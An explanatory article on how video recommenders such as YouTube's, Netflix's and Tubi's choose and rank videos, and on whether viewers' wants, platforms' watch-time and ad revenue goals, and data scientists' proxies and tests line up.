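# Whose goals does video recommendation serve? Viewers' interests, platforms' watch time and data scientists' aims

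## How does a video recommender decide what to show?

A video recommender is the software that picks which videos a person sees on a service such as YouTube, Netflix or Facebook Reels, and in what order. On YouTube, its picks fill the homepage and the "Up next" panel beside a playing video. In a short-video feed, it chooses each clip that appears after a swipe. In its early days, YouTube mostly ranked videos by popularity and put the top ones on a single "Trending" page, which few people watched. YouTube says recommendations now drive more viewing on the site than channel subscriptions or searches do.

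Viewers, the platform and data scientists all have a direct stake in those picks. The platform is the company that runs the service and usually sells advertising around the videos. Data scientists, a term that here includes analysts and engineers, design, train, test and launch the recommender. Creators, who make the videos, and advertisers, who pay to appear beside them, also depend on the outcome. Understanding the recommender's steps makes it easier to judge whether all these people want the same things from it.

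### From billions of videos to one screen

A recommender can't evaluate every video in the library each time someone opens the app, so it works in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes two: candidate generation, which selects a shortlist from the library, and ranking, which puts the shortlist in order. The Morning Paper's blog summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, reports that candidate generation narrowed millions of videos to hundreds at the time.

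During training, the 2016 system learned an embedding for every video, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. It then calculated a position for each viewer from the average embedding of the videos they had watched, along with their search history, location and similar facts. The videos nearest that position made the shortlist.

YouTube now uses a language model for part of the search through its billions of videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each video gets a short code computed from its content, and training makes the codes more similar for videos that people tend to watch together. A version of Google's Gemini model then takes a record of the viewer's recent watches, roughly the last hundred in one set of experiments, and generates the codes of likely next videos, much as a chatbot generates words. Fewer than 5% of the codes it generates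 are invalid.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps on a large video platform. For each candidate, a model estimates several ways the viewer might respond, such as the chance of a click and the minutes of watching that would follow. The next step combines these predictions into a single ranking score per video, and the software sorts the candidates by that score. A final step adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, so that one topic does not fill the screen.

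In its simplest form the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a prediction about the viewer's behaviour, and each w is a weight that sets how much that prediction counts. Data scientists set the weights, often by running an automatic search for the values that do best on a chosen measure. *UniRec* (2026), a study that uses data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service with more than 100 million daily viewers, compares a more elaborate method with weighted sums of this kind. Wu and colleagues report that YouTube has replaced its hand-designed formula with a small neural network that learns from data how to combine the predictions, though the network must still produce one number per video.

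The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose four videos remain on the shortlist, and the model predicts how many minutes this viewer would spend on each and the chance that the viewer would give it four or five stars out of five if asked. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted minutes | Chance of a high rating | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 30 |
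|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 3 | 0.60 | 9 | 21 |
| Replay of a long live stream | 9 | 0.30 | 12 | 18 |
| News clip | 2 | 0.50 | 7 | 17 |
| Prank compilation | 6 | 0.20 | 8 | 12 |

When ratings have a weight of 10, the live stream ranks first, with a score of 1 × 9 + 10 × 0.30 = 12. Raising the weight to 30 moves the cooking lesson above it and drops the prank compilation from third place to last. The videos, viewer and predictions are the same in both columns.

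What the viewer does with the resulting list goes back into the system. YouTube's ranking network trains continuously on viewing records from the past few days, according to Wu and colleagues. This makes the recommender part of a feedback loop, in which people's choices supply the data that train it and its output influences their next choices (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*).

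A video that the recommender never shows gets no clicks, so the logs contain no evidence that anyone would have liked it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) model how a system can keep underestimating a viewer's taste for some kind of video. It shows little of that kind, so the viewer has few chances to respond and the estimate stays too low. YouTube addresses this problem, at least partly, by occasionally moving a random candidate to the top of the list to see how viewers respond.

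Over longer periods the loop may also narrow what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated it with purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm. When they kept the share of choices that came from recommendations fixed, the variety in each person's consumption fell over time under every recommender they tried. The simulation did not cover video, but its results are a reason to look for the same effect there.

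### Clicks are plentiful and ratings are rare

Two kinds of response feed the loop. Explicit feedback is an opinion that someone gives on purpose. Google's guidance for designers of AI products lists surveys, ratings and thumbs up or down as examples. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the software records, such as a click, a skip or the number of minutes watched. Even the videos a viewer ignores are among the signals that YouTube lists on its help pages.

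Implicit feedback is far more plentiful because every impression (one showing of one video to one viewer) produces some, whereas a viewer has to stop to give a rating. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports thousands of survey answers a day across the company's video feeds, yet still calls such feedback "extremely sparse". For comparison, YouTube has said its system learns from over 80 billion signals of all kinds a day.

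Platforms therefore use the few answers they have to predict what everyone else would have answered. YouTube trains a model on completed surveys to make these predictions, and keeps some real answers out of the training to check them. Meta does much the same with a one-question survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Implicit feedback is hard to interpret because one action can have several causes. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube Shorts, points out that a long watch may reflect enjoyment or mere passivity, while a short one may mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a hunt for something else. In Meta's survey, viewers agreed about only 48.3% of the videos that the company's earlier rules of thumb had marked as matching their interests. A model that Meta trained on survey answers raised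 the figure to 63.2%, which still leaves more than a third of its positive guesses wrong.

Explicit feedback also has faults. People who answer surveys may differ from those who swipe past them, and Meta reweights survey responses to correct for this. A deliberate act such as sharing doesn't always express approval either. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who shares every video, even those they would rate one or two stars, so their shares carry almost no information about which videos they like.

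### Objectives and proxies

A recommender's objective is the quantity its builders set it to maximise. YouTube's help pages list two goals for its algorithm, which are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Software can maximise only a number it can compute. Neither goal is such a number, and nobody can measure satisfaction directly. Data scientists therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one they cannot measure directly.

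YouTube groups its measures of a video's performance by what they are meant to show. Click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click, shows whether viewers choose the video. Average view duration shows how long they stay. Likes, dislikes and surveys are supposed to show whether they enjoy it. All of these are proxies, and each can mislead in a different way.

Clicks can be a misleading measure of what viewers want. YouTube describes a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on a promising title, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries another video, and another. A system that counts clicks would treat each of these videos as a success. Watch time would show that they weren't, so YouTube's 2016 ranking model ranked videos by expected watch time. But watch time depends on a video's length, and Chang and colleagues note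 that the obvious correction, using the fraction of the video watched, favours short videos.

An objective and a proxy are different things, even when a platform uses one number for both. When a recommender maximises minutes watched, minutes are its objective. They are also a proxy if the people who chose them did so because they hoped minutes would track satisfaction.

### Testing on stored data and on live viewers

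Data scientists can use records of past viewing to test whether a new version of a recommender is better. They hide the end of each record and check whether the model ranks the hidden videos near the top. For example, He et al. trained versions of their language model on seven days of YouTube data from July 2025 and tested them on data from the eighth day. In one comparison, the best version included the video the viewer actually watched next among its ten suggestions 28% of the time, and the weakest did so 19% of the time.

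Such tests on stored data cost little and put no viewers at risk. More than 70% of published studies of recommenders rely on them, according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026). Mancino and colleagues stress that the tests' value depends on the assumption that a good result on old records predicts a good result in use. The records contain responses only to what an earlier recommender showed. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) lists this kind of selection bias among the main difficulties of ranking on a large video platform. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) still calls reliably linking stored-data results to live results a critical challenge.

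The alternative is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of viewers different versions of the system and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference between large groups can be attributed to the version they used.

Tests on stored data and A/B tests can disagree. On stored data, the new model that Chang and colleagues built for YouTube Shorts predicted likes better than the existing model but was slightly worse at predicting whether viewers would finish a video. In a 14-day A/B test, it raised the platform's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. A team that had looked only at completion in the stored data might have rejected the model.

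An A/B test still measures only what its designers chose to measure, over the weeks that it ran. Wu and colleagues tried a version of YouTube's ranking that ignored the value of what viewers might do elsewhere on the site if they left a list without clicking. Their satisfaction measure rose by 0.2% when they counted only what came from recommendations on the page where a video plays, but it fell by 0.46% across the whole platform. Measures also often move in opposite directions within a single test. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a live trial on a video platform in which likes and comments rose slightly while watch time and shares fell slightly. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of these measures one cares about.

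### When two parties want different lists

In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) name the groups with a stake in a recommender. Consumers receive the recommendations, providers supply the items, and the "system" stakeholder is the organisation that runs the service. Third parties, such as regulators, do not use the software directly but have an interest in what it does. These groups' goals may compete. Burke and colleagues give the example of an imaginary music service that earns more by favouring popular artists, at the expense of lesser-known ones who are trying to build an audience. Their scheme has no separate category for data scientists, who in practice choose many of the proxies, weights and tests and have their own targets to meet.

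Two parties' goals conflict if turning each goal into an objective and ranking the same candidate videos by it gives different lists. This test is more precise than comparing the goals in words, since "satisfaction" and "growth" sound compatible.

Suppose the platform wants minutes watched, while the viewer wants whatever they would rate highly. Ranked by minutes, the same four videos run live stream, prank compilation, cooking lesson, news clip. Ranked by ratings, they run cooking lesson, news clip, live stream, prank compilation. If the screen has room for only two videos, the two rankings would fill it with entirely different ones. The definition also allows for degrees, and here the rankings disagree about four of the six pairs of videos. This disagreement affects the top of the screen, so it matters more than one confined to places that no one scrolls down to.

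In real systems, too, the choice of measure can change which method looks better. He and colleagues compared the long videos that their language model suggested with those from YouTube's older method. Viewers clicked on the new suggestions 1.42 times as often and watched a larger fraction of each video, but they spent only 0.72 times as many minutes per view. Which method someone prefers therefore depends on whether they care more about finished videos or minutes per view. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives a starker example from YouTube's own recommendation lists. The candidate closest in content to the video that the viewer went on to watch ranked about where it would have by chance, so an order by similarity was almost unrelated to YouTube's order.

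A platform can try to serve several aims with one score. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker whose designers wanted it to meet business requirements and improve viewers' long-term satisfaction. The weights given to such aims matter mainly when the aims would rank the candidates differently, because the weights then decide which aim prevails. One aim can override another without anyone meaning harm. An engineer who gives minutes watched a heavy weight may sincerely believe that people watch what they want to watch (economists call this assumption revealed preference), and the company may sincerely want contented viewers.

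## What do viewers want from recommendations?

Viewing records show what people chose from the videos a recommender offered, but researchers have to ask viewers what they would have liked to be offered. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, studied 15 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, who watched YouTube Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions. A browser extension let them write short requests to see more of something or to avoid it. The participants wrote 106 requests to see more and 48 to avoid something.

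Most requests named a subject, such as healthy recipes, Formula 1 or weightlifting techniques. Among the things people asked to avoid, poor quality stood out, including "ai slop" (cheap, mass-produced AI videos), "brainrot", "ragebait" and sponsored content. Seven participants had a basic version of the extension, which steered the feed only when they wrote a request or pressed a button. Of the videos they watched, 20.3% matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 49.3% for the eight people whose version kept steering the feed in the background. The groups were too small for precise estimates, and some of the videos that didn't match a request may have been welcome surprises.

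People also struggle to describe what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe an ideal feed for Bluesky, a mostly text-based social network. A language model then interviewed some of them, raising questions they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description and 23% were neutral.

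Another approach is to record both what people do and what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults scrolled through eight news posts for a minute, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Unlike a plain question, this method made them accept less of one thing to get more of another.

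Viewers don't mention everything they want when asked directly, however. The participants in *Compass* wrote mainly about topics and seldom about the variety or pace of the feed, perhaps because the prompts appeared beside whatever video was playing. The four wants below therefore come partly from requests and partly from complaints, ratings and behaviour. Viewers want good videos, videos like those they already enjoy, some unfamiliar videos, and videos that are no longer than necessary.

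### Quality is easier to recognise than to measure

Quality includes accuracy, craft and depth, and a single rating can't separate them. A viewer who believes a false video may well give it five stars. Pew Research Center (2018) found that 64% of YouTube users at least sometimes came across videos that seemed obviously false. The survey is old and could include only falsehoods that people noticed. According to YouTube's *Recommendations* page, the company also considers a channel's reputation and quality. Reputation may be a reasonable proxy for accuracy, but a careful newcomer hasn't built a reputation yet.

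YouTube's *Beyond the Frame* reports that 91% of 12,000 people surveyed in nine countries in 2024 agreed that high-quality video has to work both technically and emotionally. The report is marketing material, and few people would disagree with that statement anyway. The more useful finding is that viewers now take clear pictures and good sound for granted.

Asking viewers about bad craft may be easier. In March 2026, YouTube began asking viewers to rate how much a video feels like AI slop, from "not at all" to "extremely", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop in content quality push* (2026). The article also cites research that classed about 21% of the first 500 videos recommended to a new account as slop. A new account has no viewing history, so that figure may not apply to an established viewer.

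Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, define a video's depth as the degree to which it develops isolated information into structured understanding, and they score it from 0 to 6. A level 0 video mainly provokes a feeling or a laugh. Level 3 shows how to do something, level 4 explains the mechanism behind it, and level 6 builds a general model that viewers could apply elsewhere. Five people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology scored a sample by hand. The researchers then compared six language models' scores with the human scores and chose Qwen3.7-Max, which gave the same score 78% of the time, to label 153,561 short videos.

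Deng and colleagues then took 13 recommenders from the research literature and trained them on about a million viewing records from 10,000 viewers over one week. They averaged the levels of each recommender's top 20 suggestions and expressed the result as a percentage of six, so a score of 100 would mean that every suggestion was at level 6. The recommenders scored between 6.7 and 7.6, while random picks scored 6.6. Yet the same recommenders were roughly a hundred times better than random picks at finding the videos that viewers went on to watch.

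The researchers conclude that these systems favour shallow videos, but their figures suggest that the lists were shallow mainly because the catalogue was. On the full data, the lists from all 13 recommenders were slightly deeper than random picks. On a smaller sample of the same data, four of the 13 fell slightly below random picks.

The labels also have limits. They rest on captions, categories and transcripts, so a wordless video of a potter at work could teach a great deal and still get no score. The list averages count unscored videos as zero, and about 11% of the videos had no transcript. More fundamentally, depth is the researchers' label. Viewers didn't report it, and nobody asked the 10,000 of them whether they wanted deeper videos. Dance and comedy are at the bottom of the scale, but a person who opened the app for a laugh may have got what they wanted.

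### More of what the viewer already likes

Viewers seem to miss personalisation when they lose it. In an experiment that YouTube describes alongside its survey, people who set aside their watch history and started a new account were less satisfied at first. Their satisfaction rose over the following week as they used the new account to find videos they liked.

To offer more of what someone likes, a recommender needs a measure of similarity. It can compare videos' categories or embeddings, or match videos to the viewer's declared interests. At least for news, declared interests capture people's main tastes but miss much of their range. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 readers had listed with the categories they clicked on. A reader's most-clicked category was on their list 77% of the time. But the overlap between all the categories a reader listed and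 those they clicked on most averaged only 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the lists among readers lowered these figures to 62% and 0.16.

A recommender can also infer viewers' tastes from their behaviour, sometimes from very little of it. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compares simulated viewers who watched every video for three seconds with others whose watch time depended on their interest in the topic. Differences of less than a minute caused large and lasting shifts in what YouTube recommended next and quickly narrowed the range of recommendations. A few seconds of curiosity or inattention could have the same effect on a real viewer's feed.

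Similar videos can also keep people watching for longer. In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave 30 university students a TikTok-style site with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from that video's own category, and for another two days they came from all five. Half the students saw the mixed suggestions first. The median watch time per session was 1,078.5 seconds with similar suggestions and 700.2 seconds with mixed ones.

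Kim and Lee compared the students' behaviour but not their satisfaction, so the extra six minutes may mean that the students enjoyed the similar videos more, or only that another video of the same kind was easy to accept. Students went back to the main feed more often with mixed suggestions, but they left the site at about the same rate.

### A correct prediction can be useless

Tests on stored data score recommenders on correct predictions, which favors suggesting videos similar to those a viewer has already watched. If a viewer watches one episode of a series every night, a recommender that suggests the next episode will usually be right, but the viewer will learn nothing from the suggestion.

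In 2005, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, changed lists of recommended books to cover more of each reader's interests. Average accuracy fell, but readers were more satisfied with the lists. A year later, *Being accurate is not enough* made the broader argument that the recommendations that score best on the standard measures are sometimes not the most useful, and that a narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field.

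Accuracy still matters, since a list of videos that don't interest the viewer is also useless. But accuracy measures judge each suggestion separately, while a viewer gets several at once. The fifth guitar lesson on a screen is less useful than the first, even if the viewer would be equally likely to watch either one on its own.

### Something new, but how much?

To a viewer, a video is novel if its topic, creator or format is unfamiliar, even if the video itself is old. Hub Entertainment Research, a market research firm, surveyed 1,600 US consumers in October 2025. NewscastStudio's *Younger viewers prefer older shows and shift to YouTube for discovery* (2025) reports that about 60% said their favourite new show of the past year was an older one with several seasons already out. Only 46% said that streaming services' recommendations had introduced them to something they liked. Many respondents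 seemed to distinguish new releases from discoveries, as 54% thought the recommendations tended to promote the services' new shows and did less to help them find something they wanted to watch, according to StreamTV Insider's *Streaming recommendations shortfall may drive viewers to YouTube*.

Some evidence suggests that people enjoy a change. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) had 68 people browse their own TikTok feeds for ten minutes and rate the content from 1 to 7. Among those who also donated their viewing histories, sessions that differed more from a person's history got slightly higher ratings. The link was statistically significant, but the study observed ordinary feeds and did not vary novelty experimentally, so some other difference between the feeds or the people could explain it.

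A list can have too much novelty as well as too little. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the dilemma for video services, where too much of the same thing bores viewers and too much variety makes the list less relevant. A rule from document search offers one way to set the balance. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, call it maximal marginal relevance. It builds a list one item at a time, and each time it picks the remaining candidate with the highest score:

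score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to items already chosen

Relevance is how well the candidate fits the viewer or the search. The second part subtracts points for resembling something already on the list. The weight λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to set. At 1, the rule ranks candidates by relevance alone, and at 0 it considers only how different they are from the items already chosen.

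Suppose a viewer is learning the guitar and the rule has already picked a tutorial on basic chords. The remaining candidates are a near-duplicate of that tutorial and a film about how guitars are made. The relevance and similarity figures are invented.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the first pick | Score with λ = 0.7 | Score with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate tutorial | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.331 | 0.697 |
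| Film on a new topic | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.620 |

With λ at 0.7, the tutorial scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331 and the film scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.46, so the viewer sees the film next, although it is less relevant. With λ at 0.9, the viewer sees the tutorial instead. The order flips when λ is about 0.83, but the formula can't be used to determine whether a higher or lower value is better for the viewer.

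Carbonell and Goldstein thought users should be able to adjust λ themselves. They suggested starting at about 0.3 for an overview of a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important parts. In a pilot with five undergraduates searching for documents, four chose the diversified ranking for a final search task. Three clearly discovered that the diversified ranking was better for finding their way around and the plain one was better for looking through related documents. A pilot with five people searching text is weak evidence about video, but viewers could easily have the same two needs, to explore a subject and to concentrate on part of it.

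### The same video again

Maximal marginal relevance compares a candidate only with other items on the same list. A topic that the viewer has watched every day for a month still counts as new if nothing else on the list covers it. The rule also doesn't stop the same video from being recommended again tomorrow.

In an interview that YouTube published in September 2026, Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, said that viewers complain in surveys about repeated recommendations (PPC Land, 2026). He said that YouTube had tested hard limits on repetition, including one that stopped it from recommending a video to the same person more than eight times, but he didn't disclose the result. People sometimes respond to a later showing, so a strict limit would remove some recommendations that would eventually have worked.

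Beaupré also described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's recent uploads. With the viewer's permission, YouTube's staff checked the logs and found that the site had recommended the uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing. An impression in the logs may therefore be one the viewer never noticed, so the number of times a video is shown is a poor measure of how repetitive a feed feels. Other people do notice repetition. In a comment on the interview, one television viewer complained that the "Recommended" row repeats for days.

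### No longer than it needs to be

A concise video takes no more time than its content needs, so a 40-minute lecture can be concise and a 50-second clip isn't if it spends 45 seconds getting to the point. One request in *Compass* was for "football match highlights", meaning the same match in less time.

Viewing logs don't directly measure concision. Suppose that two videos explain equally well how to fix a dripping tap, one in 4 minutes and the other in 11. If a viewer watches either one to the end, its completion rate is 100%, but the longer video scores higher on minutes watched, even though it took seven more minutes to give the same help. Beaupré acknowledged part of this problem when he said, "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable." His example was a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes.

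Chang and colleagues review several ways to correct watch time for video length. One compares a video only with others of similar duration. Another separates the time people spend watching out of interest from the time they take to realise that they aren't interested. A third estimates how long the viewer would have kept watching if the video had been longer. These methods allow a fairer comparison of interest in short and long videos, but they don't estimate how many minutes the content needed. That would require a person or software to judge the content itself.

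Trimming a video can also reduce its depth. To test their labels, Deng and colleagues altered the transcripts and scored them again. Lengthening transcripts by about half with meaningless text changed almost none of the scores. But when they shortened the transcripts of 46 high-scoring videos by about 27% on average, 39% of the videos moved by one or two levels. This may be partly because the model tends to give a lower score when the evidence for a higher one is incomplete. But a tighter edit can also remove reasons and exceptions that an explanation needs.

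### One viewer, several different lists

The conflict test from the previous section also applies to a single viewer, whose different wants can each favor a different video even before the platform's interests are considered. For someone who has just finished a beginner's guitar lesson, the most similar next video would be another beginner's lesson, the deepest might be an hour-long course on harmony, the most novel would be a film about guitar-making, and the most concise would be a 40-second demonstration of a single chord.

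Quality and novelty can conflict when a recommender uses a channel's reputation as evidence of quality. Such a recommender will tend to favour established creators, so a viewer who wants unfamiliar ones may have to look further down the list.

Participants in *Compass* also disagreed with one another, splitting almost evenly on some broad themes. For example, they made three requests for more fashion and shopping and four to avoid it. Their wishes also changed with their daily lives, which often prompted requests such as "New York Restaurants" and "Champions League".

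Tastes on TikTok seem to shift from one day to the next. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos in participants' donated histories into 100 groups by content. On a typical day, a person spent about half their watch time on five groups, but around four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a person's top five groups accounted for about 22% of their watch time. TikTok chose what to show, so part of this turnover may come from the recommender rather than the viewer.

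What the same person wants from a video can also depend on why they are watching. *FocusView* (2025), a study of how people with ADHD watch informational videos, found that some could tolerate more distraction in casual videos than in academic or news videos. Several wanted to adjust long videos to make them easier to follow but could manage 30 seconds to a minute without changes. One participant said they would take a video as it was when watching in bed to relax.

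YouTube's recommender takes the time of day and the device into account, PPC Land reports. Beaupré gave the example of saving a long video for an evening in front of the television, when people don't want to pick up the remote every five or ten minutes. He gave no figures on how much viewers' wants change over a day, but he said YouTube weights its signals differently for different people, and for the same person at different times. Minutes watched may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike may reveal more on a phone, where the buttons are easier to press.

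## Why do platforms pursue watch time?

A platform that depends on advertising can show ads only to people who are watching. Its income from ads is roughly:

platform's ad revenue = hours watched × ads per hour × price per ad × (1 − creators' share)

The creators' share is the fraction of ad money that the platform passes on to the people who made the videos. The recommender mainly affects hours watched. Other staff decide how many ads to insert, and advertisers decide how much to pay for each. If nothing else changes, 10% more viewing brings in 10% more money, which is the simplest reason for a platform to want watch time.

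The other terms can change too, and then revenue no longer rises and falls with minutes watched. The figures in this table are invented, and the revenue is what advertisers pay before creators get their share.

| Case | Hours watched | Ads per hour | Ads shown | Price per ad | Ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 4 | 4,000,000 | 1 cent | $40,000 |
| More viewing | 1,100,000 | 4 | 4,400,000 | 1 cent | $44,000 |
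| More ads, less viewing | 900,000 | 6 | 5,400,000 | 1 cent | $54,000 |
| More ads, less viewing, lower price | 900,000 | 6 | 5,400,000 | 0.7 cents | $37,800 |

If a platform goes from four ads an hour to six and viewing falls by 10%, it still shows 35% more ads, because 0.9 × 6 ÷ 4 = 1.35. At a constant price per ad, viewing would have to fall by a third to wipe out the extra revenue. But advertisers may pay less per ad when more are on sale, and a price drop of about 26% would cancel the gain from showing 35% more ads.

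Revenue also depends on which videos people watch and how much advertisers spend. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), executives of YouTube's parent company said that Shorts earn more per hour watched than traditional YouTube videos in several countries, including the United States. In those countries, a recommender could raise revenue by moving viewers from long videos to Shorts, even if total watch time stayed the same. Alphabet also said that YouTube's ad revenue grew more slowly at the end of 2025 partly because a US election had raised ad spending in the same months of 2024.

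YouTube's ad revenue grew 9.2% year on year to $11.21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Keys (2026) in *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3*. Growth had been 13% in the second quarter, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Advertising and subscriptions together first brought in more than $50 billion over twelve months in 2024, AdExchanger reported, and they passed $60 billion in 2025.

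### Ads compete with videos for the viewer's time

Rafieian, Kapoor and Sharma (2023), in *Multi-Objective Personalization of the Length and Skippability of Video Advertisements*, measured how much viewing a platform loses when it shows more advertising. They worked with vdo.ai, which supplies videos and ads to publishers' websites, to run a four-day experiment with more than 50,000 people. Before a video began, each person got a 60-second ad they could skip, a 15-second ad they couldn't skip, or no ad. Both ads promoted the same product and used the same footage.

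People who got the long ad watched 13.5 seconds more advertising on average than those who got the short one, but they watched 9.5 percentage points less of the video. Without an ad, people watched 15 points more of the video than with the short ad and 24 points more than with the long one. A person with time to spare may watch more of both ads and videos, so Rafieian and colleagues used the random assignment to isolate the effect of the advertising. They estimate that every 15 extra seconds of ads reduced video viewing by about 13 seconds, so total viewing time hardly changed but more of it went to ads.

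In an earlier experiment on YouTube, Pashkevich and colleagues (2012) found that people watched more video and were more satisfied when they could skip ads. The two results may be compatible, because a skip button can reduce the time people spend on ads if they use it early, or increase it if the skippable ad is four times as long and some people keep watching.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if the company chose an ad format for each person. One compromise would raise ad viewing by 61% and reduce video viewing by 4%, compared with choosing formats only to maximise video viewing. Another would raise video viewing by 47% and reduce ad viewing by 13%, compared with choosing them only to maximise ad viewing. But one format was better on both counts in only about 3% of cases, so the company would usually have to decide how much video viewing to give up for more advertising.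 The experiment covered one product's ads over four days, and it can't show whether people who saw more advertising came back less often in later months.

### What happened when Tubi predicted minutes

The streaming service Tubi shows ads with its films and series. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (Zheng, Chen and Niu, 2025), a paper by Tubi engineers, states that longer viewing creates more chances to show ads, which brings in more revenue. Tubi's existing ranking model predicted clicks and gave more weight to clicks that led to long viewing. The engineers replaced it with one that predicted viewing time directly.

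Viewing times are awkward to predict because most of them are zero. Viewers ignore most of the titles they see, and the times for the rest are spread over a wide range. The Tweedie distribution, which insurers use for claims, has this shape. It treats the total as a sum:

X = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_M, with X = 0 when M = 0

In insurance, M is the number of claims a customer makes in a year, often zero, and each C is the cost of one claim. At Tubi, M is the number of interests a title appeals to among the people sharing a screen, and each C is the viewing time from one of those interests.

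A model learns by adjusting its predictions to reduce a penalty for errors. With the setting that fitted Tubi's data best, the penalty is:

penalty = 2y / √ŷ + 2√ŷ

Here y is the actual viewing time and ŷ is the prediction. The penalty is lowest when the two are equal, and an error of the same size adds less to it when the viewing time is long. Predicting 10 minutes when someone watches 20 adds about 26 times as much as predicting 110 when someone watches 120. Ordinary regression, which squares the error, would penalize both mistakes equally, so a few very long viewing times could have too much influence on the model.

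In a simulation of 10,000 viewers, the Tweedie model produced 21% more viewing than a click model weighted by viewing time. When Tubi tested the Tweedie model on real viewers for a week, viewing time per device rose by only 0.15% and revenue by 0.4%, while the share of people who watched for more than five minutes fell by 0.17%. Zheng and colleagues call all three changes significant but give no margins of error.

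Since revenue rose faster than viewing time, Tubi must have earned about 0.25% more per minute. The company may have shown more ads per hour or sold them at higher prices, but the paper doesn't separate the two. The fall in the third measure suggests that slightly fewer people found something worth staying for, while those who stayed watched longer. Zheng and colleagues consider that decline acceptable in exchange for more viewing and revenue. They didn't measure whether viewers were more satisfied.

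### When viewers pay by the month

A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in the same amount each month whether they watch for 5 hours or 50, and the extra hours cost money to deliver. The total revenue from that subscriber depends on how long they keep paying. At a hypothetical price of $12 a month, someone who stays for 20 months brings in $240, compared with $120 from someone who leaves after 10.

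Such a service still has a reason to track watch time, because people who hardly watch are likely to cancel. But watch time is a proxy for renewal, and it may not be a good one for people who already watch a lot. Someone who subscribes for one series they love could be as likely to renew as someone who leaves the television on all day. A recommender optimized for renewals might therefore promote that series even if other programs would add more watch time.

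YouTube earns money from both ads and subscriptions. *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports that its Music and Premium services had passed 150 million subscribers by October 2026, though Keys notes that this includes free trials. Alphabet doesn't publish the revenue from these subscriptions separately, but includes it in "subscriptions, platforms and devices", which also covers other Google products and brought in $14.29 billion for the quarter. Alphabet told investors in February 2026 that when a viewer switches from watching ads to paying for Music and Premium, YouTube's ad revenue falls slightly but the business as a whole gains.

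### How YouTube moved from views to watch time

When the engineering director Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about views. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But they then noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next, partly because of misleading titles like those that disappointed the tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights.

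YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that time watched would replace clicks as the leading indicator for recommendations. It compared the old system to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. The change took effect on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Business Insider that he was anxious until the data showed as many people as ever were visiting the site and watch time was rising.

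Some creators lost much of their income. One phoned Goodrow to say he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow thought the man's videos had been misleading.

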